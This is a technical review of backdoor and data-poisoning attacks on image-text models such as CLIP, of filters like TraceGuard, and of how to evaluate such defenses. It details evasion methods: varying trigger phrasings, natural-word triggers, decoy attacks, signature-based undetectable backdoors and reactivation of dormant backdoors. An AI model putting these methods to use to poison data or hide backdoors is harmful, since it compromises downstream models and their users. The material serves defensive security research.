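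However, most of these datasets consisted entirely of poisons, and the attack's strength depended on the percentage of poisons in the training set. Two thousand poisons in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. This fits the necessity argument, since a faint pattern needs a large share of the data to have any effect. It also means the argument offers little reassurance to someone who trains on a dataset from a single untrusted supplier.

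### Six measurements on a dog that encodes like a cat

A defender filtering data has no trained model and doesn't know which pairs are poisoned, so they can't compute any of these gradients. TraceGuard replaces the gradients with six measurements on embeddings from a frozen public encoder, CLIP ViT-B/32. The derivation is about the representations of the victim's model as it trains on the poisons, but these embeddings come from a different model that was not trained on them. Li and colleagues call separation in the six features "an empirical prediction, not a guarantee of the derivation".

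A clean-label poison like Nightshade's could be a dog photo captioned "a dog on a beach" that the encoder places among cats. TraceGuard uses ten neighbors, but three are enough to show the method.

The three nearest images are cat photos, and their captions have similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.25 to "a dog on a beach". The average, 0.25, is the pair's image-to-text support. The nearest images to an ordinary dog photo show other dogs, so its support might be 0.75. Text-to-image support instead finds the pairs with the nearest captions, which describe other dogs on beaches, and averages the similarity between their images and the original pair's image.

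Neighbor disagreement compares two routes through the data. The first goes from the altered photo to its nearest images, then from each of those to the pairs with the nearest captions, and ends among cats. The second goes from the photo's caption to the nearest captions, then from each of those to the pairs with the nearest images, and ends among dogs. If each route spreads evenly over three pairs and the two share no pairs, the distance between the two distributions is $\sqrt{6\times(1/3)^2}\approx0.82$. For an ordinary dog photo, both routes lead to much the same dogs, so the distance is close to zero.

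The support gap measures how much similarity drops from one modality to the other. If the altered photo has an average similarity of 0.85 to its nearest images and an image-to-text support of 0.25, the gap is 0.60. The method also computes the gap from text to image and keeps the larger of the two.

The last two features concern phrases. Text-span frequency is the share of the whole corpus that contains the pair's most common phrase. Erasure gain is the largest rise in image-to-text support that results from deleting one phrase from the caption. With invented numbers, the two dog photos compare as follows:

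| Feature | Suspicious if | Ordinary dog | Altered dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text support | low | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Text-to-image support | low | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Neighbor disagreement | high | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Support gap | high | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Text-span frequency | high | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Erasure gain | high | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The phrase features provide little evidence of this poison because its caption is ordinary. They are meant to detect attacks that repeat a target phrase or insert one into a true caption, as Liang and colleagues did in BadCLIP++. For example, deleting "a ripe banana" from "a dog a ripe banana on a beach" should bring the caption much closer to those of the photo's neighbors.

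Poisons that are close together can go undetected by the support measurements because their nearest neighbors are other poisons with matching text. This probably happened with MP-Nav, which takes its poisons from one visual neighborhood. Its typical poison had higher image-to-text support than a typical clean pair. Neighbor disagreement still detected 75% of these poisons at a false-positive rate of 5%.

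### From six measurements to one decision

The six features have different scales, so TraceGuard ranks the whole corpus on each one. It keeps five rankings instead of averaging all the ranks, because an average would dilute the signal from an attack that stands out on only one feature. The first combines the two support features, and the second uses neighbor disagreement alone. The third combines the erasure gain with phrase frequency, and the fourth combines it with the support gap. The fifth uses each pair's most suspicious rank on any feature.

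TraceGuard then counts how many of the five rankings place each pair in their top 10%. It picks the ranking whose top pairs have the highest counts and chooses a cut-off that separates the top fraction $p$ from the rest. Let $c$ be the average count above the cut-off minus the average below it. The method tries a fixed list of fractions from 1% to 70% and chooses the one that maximizes $p(c-2)$, provided that $c$ is at least 1. If the top 5% has an average count of 4.2 and the rest 0.3, the score is $0.05\times1.9=0.095$. If the top 10% has an average of 2.9 and the rest 0.2, the score is 0.07, so the method would choose 5% over 10%.

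TraceGuard then revises the selection. If a phrase recurs among the selected pairs but is rare in the corpus, all pairs containing it form an alternative selection. A sharp drop in the feature values just below the top of a ranking can define another alternative. TraceGuard removes the qualifying alternative with the largest contrast $c$, or the original selection if none qualifies. This revision can affect the results more than the cut-off does. On MP-Nav, it raised poison recall from 5.0% to 100% and lowered the clean false-positive rate from 20.1% to 4.4%.

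### What the nineteen attacks show

Averaged over 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poisons, more than twice VDC's share, but also removed 5.4% of the clean pairs. It caught at least 90% of the poisons in every attack, and 13 of the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time after training on the filtered data.

High recall did not always stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91.33% of the ToxicTextCLIP poisons, but the attack success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. TokenSwap, an attack on picture-describing assistants, still succeeded 39.2% of the time.

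These results are better evidence about the filter than about the necessity argument. If a trace exists because an attack works, a failed attack need not leave one. CorruptEncoder had an undefended ASR of only 0.02% in these tests, yet TraceGuard found all of its poisons and removed no clean pairs. CBV's undefended ASR was only 4.4%, and the filter found 90% of its poisons. In both cases the filter must have responded to how the poisons were built, regardless of their influence on the model.

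An experiment by Li and colleagues bears more directly on the argument. They made weak, intermediate and full-strength versions of five attacks, using the same number of poisons. The stronger the attack, the further the poisons' feature values were from those of clean pairs. This fits the argument, but they weakened four of the attacks by reducing the alignment between the poisons and their target, which may change the features directly. No single feature worked on every attack. Neighbor disagreement caught 90% of the Shadowcast poisons at a 5% false-positive rate, while the best feature for BadCLIP caught 28%.

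The other experiment measured the rank correlation between each feature and an estimate of each example's influence, computed from gradients in a trained model. For BadCLIP, the correlation was 0.76 for both support features. For BadCLIP++, it was 0.67 for neighbor disagreement but only 0.06 and 0.12 for the two phrase features. For the Text-Guided Backdoor, no feature's correlation exceeded 0.26, although TraceGuard found all of the attack's poisons.

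### An ordinary word as the trigger

*Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Text-Guided Backdoor. Most backdoors need someone to add the trigger when the model is in use, but this one is triggered by a word that users type anyway. Its main target is composed image retrieval, in which a user supplies a picture and text describing a change, and the model finds an image that fits both.

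In one dataset, 116 of the 28,225 training queries contained the word "flower". Zhang and colleagues changed the correct answer for all 116 to a picture of Hello Kitty. The fine-tuned model then returned that picture first for 98.63% of test queries with the word "flower", and its performance on other queries hardly changed.

The attack depends heavily on how many clean uses of the word remain. When the team altered only 70 of the 116 queries, the ASR fell to 44.29%. A data-only attacker who can add queries but can't edit existing ones does even worse. The picture appeared in the top five results 56.62% of the time with 70 added queries made by copying real ones and inserting the word, and 2.28% of the time with 70 written by a language model.

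Zhang and colleagues could also raise or lower the attack's strength by slightly altering the poisoned images during training. Changes that make an image harder to learn from make the model rely more on the word. This requires access to the fine-tuning process, so it assumes a training-control attacker. The strengthened backdoor was also harder to remove. Five passes over clean data cut the ordinary version's top-five success rate from 100% to about 10%, while the strengthened version stayed above 60%.

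TraceGuard had 100% recall on this attack because of phrase frequency, which alone detected every poison at a 5% false-positive rate. An attacker who knows this could simply vary the wording.

### When the attacker knows the filter

Li and colleagues adapted three attacks with full knowledge of TraceGuard. They spread two, four or eight alternative phrasings of the target text over the poisons, altered the images so that each image's neighborhood matched that of its text, or did both. To alter the images, they used the same encoder as the filter and changed color values by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The tables give percentages averaged over three training runs.

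| Adaptation | BadCLIP++: undefended ASR | Recall | Residual ASR | MP-Nav: undefended ASR | Recall | Residual ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.40 | 100.00 | 4.20 | 94.33 | 100.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 phrasings | 86.47 | 100.00 | 4.20 | 95.39 | 100.00 | 0.67 |
| 4 phrasings | 87.33 | 100.00 | 9.00 | 95.44 | 100.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 phrasings | 87.20 | 100.00 | 9.00 | 95.06 | 100.00 | 0.67 |
| Images | 8.80 | 99.67 | 9.40 | 3.89 | 75.00 | 0.83 |
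| Images, 2 phrasings | 3.27 | 99.67 | 10.73 | 3.50 | 80.00 | 0.72 |
| Images, 4 phrasings | 8.07 | 1.00 | 10.20 | 2.56 | 80.00 | 1.00 |
| Images, 8 phrasings | 9.27 | 1.00 | 9.60 | 2.39 | 75.00 | 0.94 |

Varying the text alone left both attacks strong, and TraceGuard still found every poison. Changing the images made both attacks fail, whether or not the poisons became harder to find. Even without a defense, the BadCLIP++ variants that cut TraceGuard's recall to 1% had attack success rates within the 4% to 11% range that models showed after filtering, so they left essentially no backdoor.

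This is the best evidence that an effective poison must leave a detectable trace, but it is weak because it shows only that one way of hiding the poisons made them ineffective. The adaptation altered each image separately while keeping it aligned with the target text, and a model may be able to fit such a pair without learning the trigger. BadCLIP's poisons had the same problem when the attackers chose only photos that already resembled bananas. A stronger attacker would optimize one shared trigger, include the neighborhood measurements in the objective, and check at each stage that the backdoor still worked. Tramèr and colleagues broke defenses that had passed adaptive tests weaker than this one.

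The Text-Guided Backdoor gave a different result. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

| Adaptation | Undefended ASR | Recall | Residual ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.46 ± 3.35 | 100.00 | 1.55 ± 0.31 |
| 2 phrasings | 33.88 ± 18.91 | 12.67 | 16.49 ± 8.15 |
| 4 phrasings | 17.44 ± 4.58 | 23.78 | 14.33 ± 6.82 |
| 8 phrasings | 11.54 ± 8.69 | 29.33 | 28.80 ± 20.30 |
| Images | 14.84 ± 8.37 | 16.89 | 21.09 ± 13.05 |
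| Images, 2 phrasings | 19.08 ± 12.80 | 12.67 | 11.88 ± 7.21 |
| Images, 4 phrasings | 18.80 ± 14.14 | 23.78 | 20.11 ± 10.75 |
| Images, 8 phrasings | 17.28 ± 14.13 | 29.33 | 30.26 ± 10.82 |

With only two phrasings, TraceGuard found 12.67% of the poisons and discarded 9.86% of the clean pairs, so it did little better than random deletion. The average attack success rate without a defense did not fall. One successful evasion is enough to refute the claim that such a filter catches every effective poison.

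The size of the damage is much less certain than the drop in recall, which doesn't depend on any training run. The undefended ASR of the two-phrasing attack has a standard deviation of almost 19 points over three runs, and in four of the eight rows the attack did better on average after filtering than before. The unmodified attack is also unstable, with an undefended ASR of 26.46% here and 79.9% in the attack-strength experiment. Zhang and colleagues reached 98.63% with their strongest version.

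### Other encoders, low poison rates and several attacks at once

The choice of encoder strongly affects which poisons TraceGuard finds. It shouldn't matter much among good encoders if a working attack always left a visible trace. Li and colleagues reran the filter on all 19 attacks with four other encoders and the same settings. With CLIP's ResNet-50, TraceGuard found all the BadCLIP++ poisons but none from the C² attack, whose trigger is a concept CLIP has already learned. With CLIP's ViT-B/16, it found 1% of the BadCLIP++ poisons and 99.58% of the C² poisons.

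Averaged over the 19 attacks, recall is 67% with the ResNet-50, 72% with ViT-B/16, 63% with OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and 28% with SigLIP, a later model from Google. The headline figure of 98.4% therefore applies to only one encoder. Three attacks were equally easy to find with all the encoders, so some traces don't depend on the choice of encoder, but a defender can't know in advance whether the attack in their data is one of those. Using several encoders and removing everything that any of them flags would help, but it could also remove a lot of clean data. With OpenCLIP, TraceGuard found every Shadowcast poison but also removed half the clean pairs.

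The results at low poison rates are harder to explain. In the main comparison, BadCLIP++ supplied about 0.3% of the training pairs and TraceGuard found all of them. In a separate test that varied the poison rate, TraceGuard found none at any of the four nonzero rates below 5%. It removed 10% of the corpus each time, so deleting pairs at random would have caught about a tenth of the poisons. Li and colleagues report the failure but don't explain why it contradicts their main result. They drew new samples of clean and poisoned pairs for the test, so the makeup of the corpus may be responsible.

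The adaptive cut-off was useful at higher poisoning rates. With 20% of the data poisoned, TraceGuard removed 20.07% of the corpus and reduced the ASR of BadCLIP++ from 99.20% to 4.00%. But attackers who poison web data use rates of 0.01% or less, where the derivation is little help. With fewer poisons, each one needs more influence, which the filter can't measure. It can measure signals such as the share of captions with a given phrase, but these shrink along with the number of poisons until they are lost among ordinary phrases. The largest corpus in these tests had about 590,000 pairs, roughly a seven-hundredth of LAION-400M.

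Mixing several attacks in one corpus caused another failure. Li and colleagues mixed 600 poisons from up to four attacks into 100,000 pairs. In the two mixtures of four attacks, TraceGuard found at least 90% of the poisons from three of the attacks but almost none from BadCLIP++ (0.67% and 0%). In a mixture of BadCLIP++ and the plain patch backdoor, it found all the BadCLIP++ poisons but only 4.67% of the patch poisons.

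The necessity argument allows for several attacks at once, since it implies a pattern for each, but TraceGuard removes only one suspicious set at the end. An attacker could exploit that by planting a crude second attack as a decoy. Running the filter again on the remaining data might find the other patterns, though each pass would presumably remove more clean data.

### Harmless data has patterns too

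Even if working poisons share a pattern, it doesn't follow that pairs with a shared pattern are poisons, and a filter needs something close to that. On data with no poisons, TraceGuard removed 5% of the pairs from Conceptual Captions, 10% of the COCO training set and 5% of the COCO validation set. From an equal mixture of four sources it removed 20%, including 41.42% of the pairs from Conceptual Captions and 5.73% of those from COCO's validation set. The method always removes something, because it falls back on the smallest fraction in its list when no cut-off qualifies, so a removal is not evidence of an attack. A defender who filters mixed sources may also discard much of one source without noticing.

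*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) concludes that every backdoor defense has to assume something about the data or the attack, so tuning alone cannot fully solve the detection problem. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of the cat photos in ImageNet and left the labels correct. The trained model then leaned toward "cat" whenever someone added a hat to another picture. Nothing in such a dataset distinguishes a planted pattern from a natural one, since cats might simply wear hats in those photos. Some triggers also exist without any poisoning. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture makes an ImageNet classifier classify it as a tennis ball.

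Khaddaj and colleagues had earlier made an assumption related to Li and colleagues' argument. They assumed that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, where strength means how much the model's output on images with the feature changes when the training set gains one more such image. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defense would have no reason to pick the weaker one as the trigger. This assumption ties detection to the attack's effect on training, which TraceGuard only approximates with a frozen encoder. Measuring strength takes a lot of computation, however. To illustrate the measurement for one simple backdoor, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small models on random halves of CIFAR-10.

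### When the attacker controls training

The necessity argument applies only to attacks made through the data. An attacker who controls training can plant a backdoor without changing the data, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such an attacker can leave no trace that anyone could find in practice.

One construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The attacker adds a hidden check to the model so that it gives the attacker's answer if the input contains a valid signature and otherwise behaves as before. For example, a bank outsources a loan classifier, and the supplier can later sell applicants a tiny change to their details that guarantees approval.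 Someone who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find even one input where the backdoor changes its answer.

An inspector who can read the model's code might notice the signature check. The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the full model and the training data. It applies to a method that passes inputs through randomly drawn features before fitting a simple classifier. The attacker runs this method faithfully on unaltered data and tampers only with the random draws. Under the standard assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one. Filtering the training data cannot expose the backdoor because every example is clean.

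The proof covers simple models with random features, not CLIP, and nobody has extended the full-inspection guarantee to a modern image-text model. Goldwasser and colleagues also thought that backdoors planted through data would probably be detectable, because filters such as spectral signatures had found them. Qi and colleagues' data-only attack evaded spectral signatures the same year, which weakens that argument.

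*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose secret trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. In that case, ordinary training has turned a set of labeled examples into a model that recognizes the trigger. A defender with the weights and equally many labeled examples can run the same training and recover the rule, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

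Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the poisoned models recognized it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. When it depended on secret weights for all 16 positions, both the poisoned models and the defenders' models stayed at chance.

This result limits how well a planted trigger can hide from a defender who has examples of it. It doesn't help someone filtering data before training, who has no labeled triggers and is looking for the poisons themselves. The proof also doesn't seem to cover clean-label attacks such as Shadowcast. It requires the training inputs to resemble the inputs that later set off the attack, but Shadowcast trains the model on altered pictures of one person and takes effect on ordinary pictures of another.

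## What an honest evaluation of a defense must report

Proofs such as Goldwasser's and Kaneko's cover special cases. Almost everything known about defenses for models like CLIP comes from experiments, and their results conflict. After CleanCLIP, the BadCLIP backdoor still worked on 89.60% of images in one group's test and on 40.1% in another's, although both groups started from the same poisoned model. Most gaps like this come from something an evaluation left out or set differently.

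### Show that the attack works

In the BadCLIP++ paper, Liang and colleagues tested CleanCLIP against 13 attacks. It left four of them with an attack success rate (ASR) below 5%, but those were the four weakest attacks, with ASRs of 50.28%, 33.49%, 2.86% and 2.69% without a defense.

The test probably didn't suit the two attacks that hardly worked. mmPoison, which scored 2.86%, links the captions of one class to pictures of another and needs no trigger, but the test counted triggered images that the model labeled as bananas. VL-Trojan, which scored 2.69%, targets assistants that answer questions about pictures. When Li and colleagues ran it on such an assistant, one defense cut its ASR by 96.56 points, so it must have worked almost every time without the defense.

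CBV hardly worked in Li and colleagues' tests, even before filtering, although its ASR was at least 84% in Guo and colleagues' own. CorruptEncoder hardly worked either, and Li and colleagues do label it a control. But they count both attacks toward their finding that 17 of 19 had an ASR of 10% or less after filtering. Without them, the count is 15 of 17. A defense paper should therefore report each attack's undefended ASR beside the figure from the attack's own paper, and explain any large gap.

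The evaluation also needs a floor, which is the ASR of the same trigger on a model that never saw a poisoned pair. Li and colleagues measured it by deleting every poisoned pair and training on the remaining data. The floor for BadCLIP++ was 5.60%, so TraceGuard's residual ASR of 4.20% is effectively zero. The floor for BadCLIP was 0.06%, so its patch did not already fool a clean CLIP model in this reproduction. However, the undefended attack was also weaker here (67.19%) than in the original paper (98.81%).

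A change in ASR is hard to interpret without the values before and after the defense. For the rival defenses, Li and colleagues report only the change. RoCLIP's change on BadCLIP is 0.00 points, which could mean that the defense failed or that its undefended model had no backdoor to remove. In the same run, RoCLIP raised clean accuracy by 25.46 points. A defense should not improve a normal model that much, so the undefended model was probably very poor.

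### Count the poisons that remain

Suppose an attacker plants $n$ poisoned pairs and needs $m$ of them to reach the model. A filter stops the attack only if its poison recall exceeds $1-m/n$. With $m=50$, the required recall rises quickly with the number planted:

| Poisoned pairs planted | Recall needed to leave fewer than 50 |
|---|---|
| 100 | over 50% |
| 300 | over 83.3% |
| 900 | over 94.4% |
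| 3,000 | over 98.3% |
| 40,000 | over 99.87% |

The last row is about 0.01% of LAION-400M. TraceGuard's average recall of 98.4% would leave 640 of those pairs in place.

ToxicTextCLIP's ASR stayed above 90% after TraceGuard's filtering. Li and colleagues' recall figures for this attack are all whole multiples of 1/900, so they evidently planted 900 pairs, of which TraceGuard missed 78. That is more than the 50 to 75 pairs Yao and colleagues needed for a backdoor with a trigger in the text.

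Li and colleagues then trained one model on each of several versions of the data:

| Pairs removed | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.16 | 83.00 |
| Everything TraceGuard flagged | 91.72 | 81.55 |
| Only the poisons TraceGuard found | 78.98 | 84.95 |
| All poisons | 1.55 | 84.67 |
| Random clean pairs | 94.42 | 84.73 |

Removing about nine tenths of the poisons lowered the ASR by two points, and removing the rest lowered it by another 77. The last row suggests that deleting clean pairs strengthens the attack, perhaps because fewer clean pairs compete with the poisons. But the undefended ASR was 93.1% in the main comparison and 81.16% here, so the difference between two runs of the same attack was almost as large as the effect of the random deletion.

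No single value of $m$ fits every attack. The next table lists the number of surviving poisons, calculated from the published recalls, beside the change in ASR.

| Attack | Filter | Planted | Left in the data | Change in ASR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | Similarity | 1,500 | 34 | −69.54 |
| BadCLIP | VDC | 1,500 | 77 | −62.92 |
| BadCLIP++ | VDC | 300 | 31 | −24.00 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | Similarity | 900 | 57 | −46.13 |
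| ToxicTextCLIP | VDC | 900 | 56 | +0.07 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | TraceGuard | 900 | 78 | +0.92 |

BadCLIP lost most of its strength with 77 poisons left, while BadCLIP++ kept most of its strength with only 31. Two filters left 57 and 56 of the ToxicTextCLIP poisons, yet one halved the attack success rate and the other left it unchanged. Either the filters left different poisons behind or the training runs were very noisy. In both cases, recall could not have predicted the result, so evaluators have to train a model on the data the filter kept.

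### Delete the same number of pairs at random

A filter removes particular pairs and also shrinks the dataset. To separate the effects of these two changes, Li and colleagues deleted the same number of pairs as TraceGuard, chosen at random. They also tried deleting the pairs with the most suspicious similarity and density scores. The table gives the ASR in percent over three training runs, with standard deviations.

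| Pairs removed | Text-Guided Backdoor | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.37 ± 12.52 | 67.19 ± 3.51 | 88.67 ± 3.16 |
| Random | 28.36 ± 22.41 | 57.51 ± 2.60 | 88.80 ± 1.80 |
| Worst similarity and density scores | 26.76 ± 10.31 | 61.95 ± 3.44 | 87.87 ± 3.01 |
| TraceGuard's choice | 1.61 ± 0.32 | 0.06 ± 0.00 | 4.20 ± 1.91 |
| All poisons | 1.27 ± 0.05 | 0.06 ± 0.00 | 5.60 ± 1.11 |

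These are the strongest results in the TraceGuard paper. On all three attacks, the filter did about as well as a perfect one, and random deletion did far worse.

The control also affects how to interpret other filters' results. Random deletion lowered BadCLIP's ASR by about ten points, even though it should have left roughly 1,425 of the 1,500 poisons in place. Training on fewer pairs may fully explain that drop. In the main comparison, the density filter lowered BadCLIP's ASR by 13.04 points. Any deletion of that size may have achieved most of this reduction, which would look like modest protection without the control.

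Clean accuracy needs the same control. On Shadowcast, TraceGuard discarded 7.39% of the clean pairs, and the model's clean performance fell from 90.17% to 72.00%. Deleting as many random clean pairs left performance at 93.00%, while deleting only the detected poisons left it at 69.67%. The drop therefore came from removing the poisons, which had been supporting the clean score. Shadowcast's captions are accurate, so the poisons probably taught the model something true about the concept in the picture.

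For cleaning methods, the matching control is plain fine-tuning on the same trusted pairs with the same learning rate. Bansal and colleagues ran this control for CleanCLIP.

### Repeat the test with other runs, poisoning rates and models

In Li and colleagues' main comparison, TokenSwap still had an attack success rate of 39.2% after TraceGuard filtering, but in their follow-up controls the rate after the same filter was 6.27%. A reader would judge the defense very differently depending on which of the two tables they saw.

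Small test sets make changes in attack success rate (ASR) harder to interpret. For the plain patch backdoor, every change in ASR that Li and colleagues report is a multiple of one eighth or one thirteenth, so they seem to have tested the attack on 8 or 13 images. With eight images, a single prediction moves the ASR by 12.5 points. In that comparison, VDC lowered the ASR by 87.5 points and TraceGuard by 37.5, although TraceGuard had removed every poison and VDC had missed a few. The drops differed because the two undefended models started at different ASRs. TraceGuard's model can't have started above about 48%, and VDC's must have started at 87.5% or more.

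The poisoning rate can change a defense's apparent quality just as much. Singh and colleagues poisoned CLIP models with their striped patch at several rates. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the ASR was 62.3% after CleanCLIP and 42.4% after PAR. At 0.25%, it was 40% after CleanCLIP and 19% after PAR. Without a defense, the ASR was still 92% at a rate of only 0.05%. A defense paper could therefore choose a low rate at which the undefended attack is still strong, and make its method look much better than it would at a higher rate.

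A filter that works at one poisoning rate can also fail at a higher one. The Concept-Guided Backdoor uses a concept in ordinary pictures as its trigger. TraceGuard caught all of its poisons when they made up 10% of the data, but only 3.38% when they made up 20%, and the ASR after filtering was 90.35%. A rule that knew the poisoning rate and removed the top 20% of one of the rankings left an ASR of 0.01%. The measurements had ranked the poisons well, but TraceGuard removed the wrong set.

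One method's lead over another can disappear on a different encoder. On the ResNet-50, BadCLIP's ASR was 40.1% after CleanCLIP and 30.4% after PAR. On ViT-B/32, the figures were 19.6% and 18.2%, which is no real difference. Singh and colleagues also tried SigLIP, a model whose training loss differs from CLIP's. There PAR cut the text overlay's ASR to 30.9%, compared with 87.6% for CleanCLIP, with slightly better ImageNet accuracy. But COCO caption retrieval fell from 85.1% to 72.7% with PAR and only to 79.9% with CleanCLIP, a drop that ImageNet accuracy alone would not have shown.

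Defenders don't know whether their data or model has been poisoned, so the evaluation also has to test the defense on unpoisoned data and models. PAR lowers an unpoisoned model's accuracy by about five points, and TraceGuard discards 5% to 20% of unpoisoned data.

### Match the settings before comparing figures

The table shows three attack-defense pairs that more than one group tested. Li and colleagues report changes instead of final figures, so their entries are estimates or upper limits.

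| Attack and defense | Tested by | Residual ASR (%) | Clean performance lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP, CleanCLIP | Liang and colleagues | 89.60 | 4.6 |
| BadCLIP, CleanCLIP | Singh and colleagues | 40.1 | 4.8 |
| BadCLIP, CleanCLIP | Li and colleagues | about 60 | 12.1 |
| Noise overlay, RoCLIP | Liang and colleagues | 88.81 | 0.7 |
| Noise overlay, RoCLIP | Singh and colleagues | 1.5 | 9.8 |
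| BadCLIP++, RoCLIP | Liang and colleagues | 97.05 | 1.9 |
| BadCLIP++, RoCLIP | Li and colleagues | at most 14.6 | 5.2 |

The top two rows are the clearest case because both use the poisoned model that Liang and colleagues released. Singh and colleagues downloaded it and cleaned it with a learning rate of 2e-5 and 250,000 trusted pairs, while the original test used 4.5e-6 and 100,000 pairs. The two cleanings reduced accuracy by about the same amount, but the better-tuned one left an ASR less than half as high, so Liang and colleagues had tested their attack against a weak version of the defense.

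This affects the headline claim of the original BadCLIP paper by Liang and colleagues, a 45.3-point lead over earlier attacks when defenses are applied. That lead is the gap between BadCLIP's 89.60% and TrojVQA's 44.30% after the gentle cleaning. Nobody has measured it with the stronger settings.

Matching defenses on clean accuracy isn't quite enough, because the attack success rate (ASR) also depends on training settings. When Singh and colleagues ran CleanCLIP on the striped patch for ten passes instead of five, clean accuracy fell to 49.7% and the ASR to 33.0%. Five passes at a higher learning rate gave nearly the same clean accuracy (49.8%) but an ASR of 16.8%. Doubling the batch size raised the ASR from 62.3% to 79.3%. The fairest comparison therefore tunes each defense separately and reports its full curve of ASR against clean accuracy.

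RoCLIP's results follow the same pattern. Liang and colleagues ran a version that lowered accuracy by one or two points and stopped very little. Singh and colleagues ran one that lowered it by almost ten points and stopped the noise overlay attack, but the striped patch still worked 82.0% of the time. When they raised the learning rate, the striped patch's success rate fell to 45.0%, but clean accuracy fell to 40.7%, leaving the model hardly usable.

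Accuracy explains at most part of the difference on BadCLIP++. Liang and colleagues planted 1,500 poisons among 500,000 pairs, and Li and colleagues planted 300 among 100,000, which is the same rate but a fifth as many poisons. The undefended model's clean accuracy is 98% in Li and colleagues' paper and 59% in Liang and colleagues', so Li and colleagues must have used a much easier classification task, probably with far fewer classes. The attackers may also differ. Li and colleagues allow only changes to the data, while the full BadCLIP++ method adds terms to the training loss, which an attacker can't do when the defender runs RoCLIP. It is unclear whether Liang and colleagues dropped those terms for this test.

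The CleanerCLIP and SafeCLIP results already contradict the BadCLIP++ abstract, which claims an ASR above 99.90% under nineteen defenses. The main tables give an ASR for only eight of them. The other eleven are filters and detectors, and Liang and colleagues scored these by how often they caught poisoned data, models or inputs. The ASR was above 99.90% under only four of the eight: plain fine-tuning, CleanCLIP, TSC, and ABL, which trains the model to unlearn suspicious samples. The abstract doesn't show which defenses the attack beat, or how thoroughly.

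### Check whether the backdoor comes back

A low residual ASR means that the original trigger rarely works on the cleaned model, but the model may still contain most of what it learned from the poisons. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) argues that backdoors often lie dormant after a defense, and that an attacker can reactivate them with a small, well-chosen change to the trigger.

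Some measurements on CLIP fit this account. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, CleanCLIP removed about 86% of the extra distance that poisoning had put between a photograph and its triggered copy. In Singh and colleagues' two-dimensional plots of image embeddings, clean and striped images were still separate after CleanCLIP but mixed together after PAR. The triangle trigger seldom fooled the PAR-cleaned ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, but it still worked in most caption searches.

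The easiest way to check for this is to score the trigger on more than one task. A stronger check is to optimize small changes to the original trigger against the cleaned model and report the highest ASR found. Enough optimization will fool any CLIP model, poisoned or not, so this check needs a control. Running the same search on a model that was never poisoned shows how much of the success comes from the leftover backdoor.

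Relearning tests also need a control, which is a model that never held a backdoor. Suppose that model needs 300 poisoned pairs to acquire a backdoor and a cleaned model needs only 30. If the defender keeps training the cleaned model on web data, it is ten times easier to attack, regardless of its ASR right after cleaning. Singh and colleagues re-poisoned a model that PAR had cleaned, but they used the usual number of poisons and didn't compare it with a model that had never held a backdoor. Their result therefore shows that the backdoor can return, but not how easily.

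This problem mostly doesn't affect filters, because a model trained on data without poisons has no old backdoor to recover. But if the filter misses a few dozen poisons, the model may learn a weak backdoor that a stronger trigger activates, so searching for a better trigger is worthwhile when evaluating filters too.

### Declare what the defense was tuned on

Singh and colleagues report that they tuned PAR, CleanCLIP and RoCLIP on a single attack, the striped patch on a ResNet-50. Readers can therefore treat every other trigger as a fresh test and give the striped-patch result less weight. This correction is small, because the striped patch gave PAR its worst result on that encoder. PAR's lead over CleanCLIP was larger on triggers not used for tuning, such as the striped overlay.

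Their disclosure also shows a weakness in the comparison. The best setting depends on how much accuracy the researcher is willing to lose. For RoCLIP, they chose a setting that left an ASR of 82.0%, but someone who valued security more would have chosen a different one from the same search.

For TraceGuard, Li and colleagues fixed one set of thresholds for all 19 attacks and used the poison labels only for scoring. That is better than tuning for each attack, but they don't name a separate set of attacks used to choose the thresholds. If they adjusted them after seeing the scores on these 19, then none of the 19 is a fresh test. There is some reason to suspect that the thresholds closely fit the tested setup, because average recall dropped sharply when the researchers changed the encoder and kept the same thresholds. The method also depends heavily on its rule about sharp drops in feature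 values. Without that rule, the attack success rate rose from 3.20% to 88.40% for BadCLIP++ and from 0.67% to 96.33% for MP-Nav.

Researchers should choose a defense's settings on some attacks, freeze those settings, and report results on other attacks, preferably ones with a different kind of trigger. Separating tuning from testing in this way is standard practice elsewhere in machine learning.

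### Make the adaptive attack strong enough to matter

When Li and colleagues altered the images of BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav to fool TraceGuard, the attacks almost stopped working even without a defense, so those tests are weak evidence about the filter. One possible reason is that the search was short, with 40 optimization steps and two restarts per image. Xu and colleagues used 2,000 steps to build Shadowcast's images, which is a simpler task because those images only have to match one embedding, while TraceGuard's attacker also has to satisfy a set of neighborhood measurements. The results look the same whether a search stopped too early or could never succeed. To distinguish the two, the evaluation should report the undefended and residual ASR at several levels of effort, for example 40, 400 and 4,000 steps, and add steps until they no longer help the attacker.

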